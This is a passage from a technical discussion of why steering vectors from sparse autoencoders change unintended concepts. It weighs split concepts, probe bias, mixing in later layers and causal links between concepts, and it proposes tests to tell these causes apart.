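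For the SSAE, this additivity is guaranteed if its vectors and the probes use the same final-layer activations, as the description suggests. Adding a vector v to the activations changes each linear probe's score by the dot product of v and the probe's weights, so the effects of two vectors add. For the ReLU and Top-K SAEs, half of the network lies between the intervention and the probes, so additivity is an empirical finding about the model.

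The printed samples of steered text cover only the ReLU and Top-K SAEs. None of these tests includes the method of Goyal and colleagues.

### Concepts split over many coordinates

If ten coordinates share a concept, steering one may change the concept only slightly, so even small side effects lower selectivity. The SSAE's theorem rules out such splitting, but the L1 norm used in training allows it. Low completeness is therefore a reason to doubt that the trained SSAE meets the theorem's conditions, but it doesn't contradict the theorem.

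Splitting a concept across ten coordinates can make steering less selective. If one coordinate mostly represents praise for scientists and another praise for dragons, steering either one changes domain as well as sentiment. This doesn't happen if all ten decoder columns point in the concept's direction. Steering all ten together would show whether splitting is the cause, since it could cancel the changes in domain.

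The training pairs may also have caused some of the mixing. Mueller and colleagues paired sentences at random, so each pair differs in an average of 2.4 of the four concepts if the label values are equally common and independent. The SSAE's main theorem also requires continuous changes, but all four concepts have only a few possible values.

The probes may exaggerate the side effects. Suppose there are four two-valued concepts, coded as −1 and 1, and each probe's score is ten times its own concept plus three times each of the others. Every probe would classify its own concept perfectly and the others no better than chance, as a good probe should. But a steering vector that changed only its target concept would still have a selectivity of only 10/18, or 0.56, because the scores for the other concepts' six values would each change by three. To calibrate the scale, researchers could generate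 sentence pairs that differ only in tense, steer with their average activation difference, and compute its selectivity.

### Later layers that mix effects

A vector can change only one concept where researchers add it and still affect several concepts in the output. Mueller and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Arad and co-authors that few SAE features both detect a concept in the input and control it in the output. Mueller's group therefore repeated their tests with the coordinates that had the largest estimated effect on the probes. Steering with these coordinates was stronger but slightly less selective.

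Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, examined how a steering vector's effect depends on the context. For a small step along a vector v, they write the change in the probability of a concept's tokens as

σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv).

Here Jv is the resulting change in the scores of all possible next tokens, and r marks the tokens that express the concept. The correlation and the standard deviations σ weight each token by its current probability. The first factor, *capacity*, measures how strongly the output reacts to v. The second, *responsiveness*, is small when the concept's tokens have almost no chance of coming next. The third, *alignment*, measures whether v favours those tokens over others.

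Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect. The direction that best promoted a concept also varied with the context. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. They studied linear probes and differences between average activations, and did not test SSAEs.

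These results don't contradict the SSAE's theorem. A concept can have one fixed direction in the activations even if the most efficient way to promote its tokens changes from sentence to sentence. If steering exactly reproduced the activations of an edited text, the later layers would produce the same output as they do for that text. But steering usually changes the activations at only some positions. If earlier words still refer to a man, later layers can use them and partly undo a change towards "woman". Setting a coordinate to five times its maximum may also produce activations unlike those of any real text.

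Mixing in later layers could explain the low selectivity of the ReLU and Top-K SAEs, but it can't explain the SSAE's low selectivity if the SSAE's intervention and the probes are in the same layer. In that case, the SSAE's selectivity wouldn't depend on steering strength either, because doubling the steering vector would double both the intended and unintended changes. The more likely causes are decoder columns that mix concepts and probes that respond to more than one concept.

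### Concepts that influence one another

Changing one concept should sometimes change another. If a model predicts a person's income partly from gender, moving its activations along a correct gender vector will change that prediction. An auditor is looking for this effect, but a selectivity score would penalize it.

The SSAE's theorem allows concepts to be correlated but doesn't describe how one influences another. Adding a decoder column to the activations changes one concept at one layer and holds the others fixed there, but the model may then compute new values for the others in later layers. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) models activations with concepts that can depend on earlier concepts and on others at the same moment, and gives conditions under which these relations are identifiable. Its experiments recovered known relations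 in synthetic data and found patterns that seemed meaningful in a real language model.

When steering one concept also changes others, researchers can edit the text to test whether the concepts are causally linked or the vector mixes them. They could change only the gender words in a biography and record how the model's output changes, including its statements about income or resignations. If steering produces the same changes, the vector has the effect the theorem guarantees, even though several concepts moved. If steering also changes concepts that the text edit didn't affect, the problem lies in the vector or the way it was applied.
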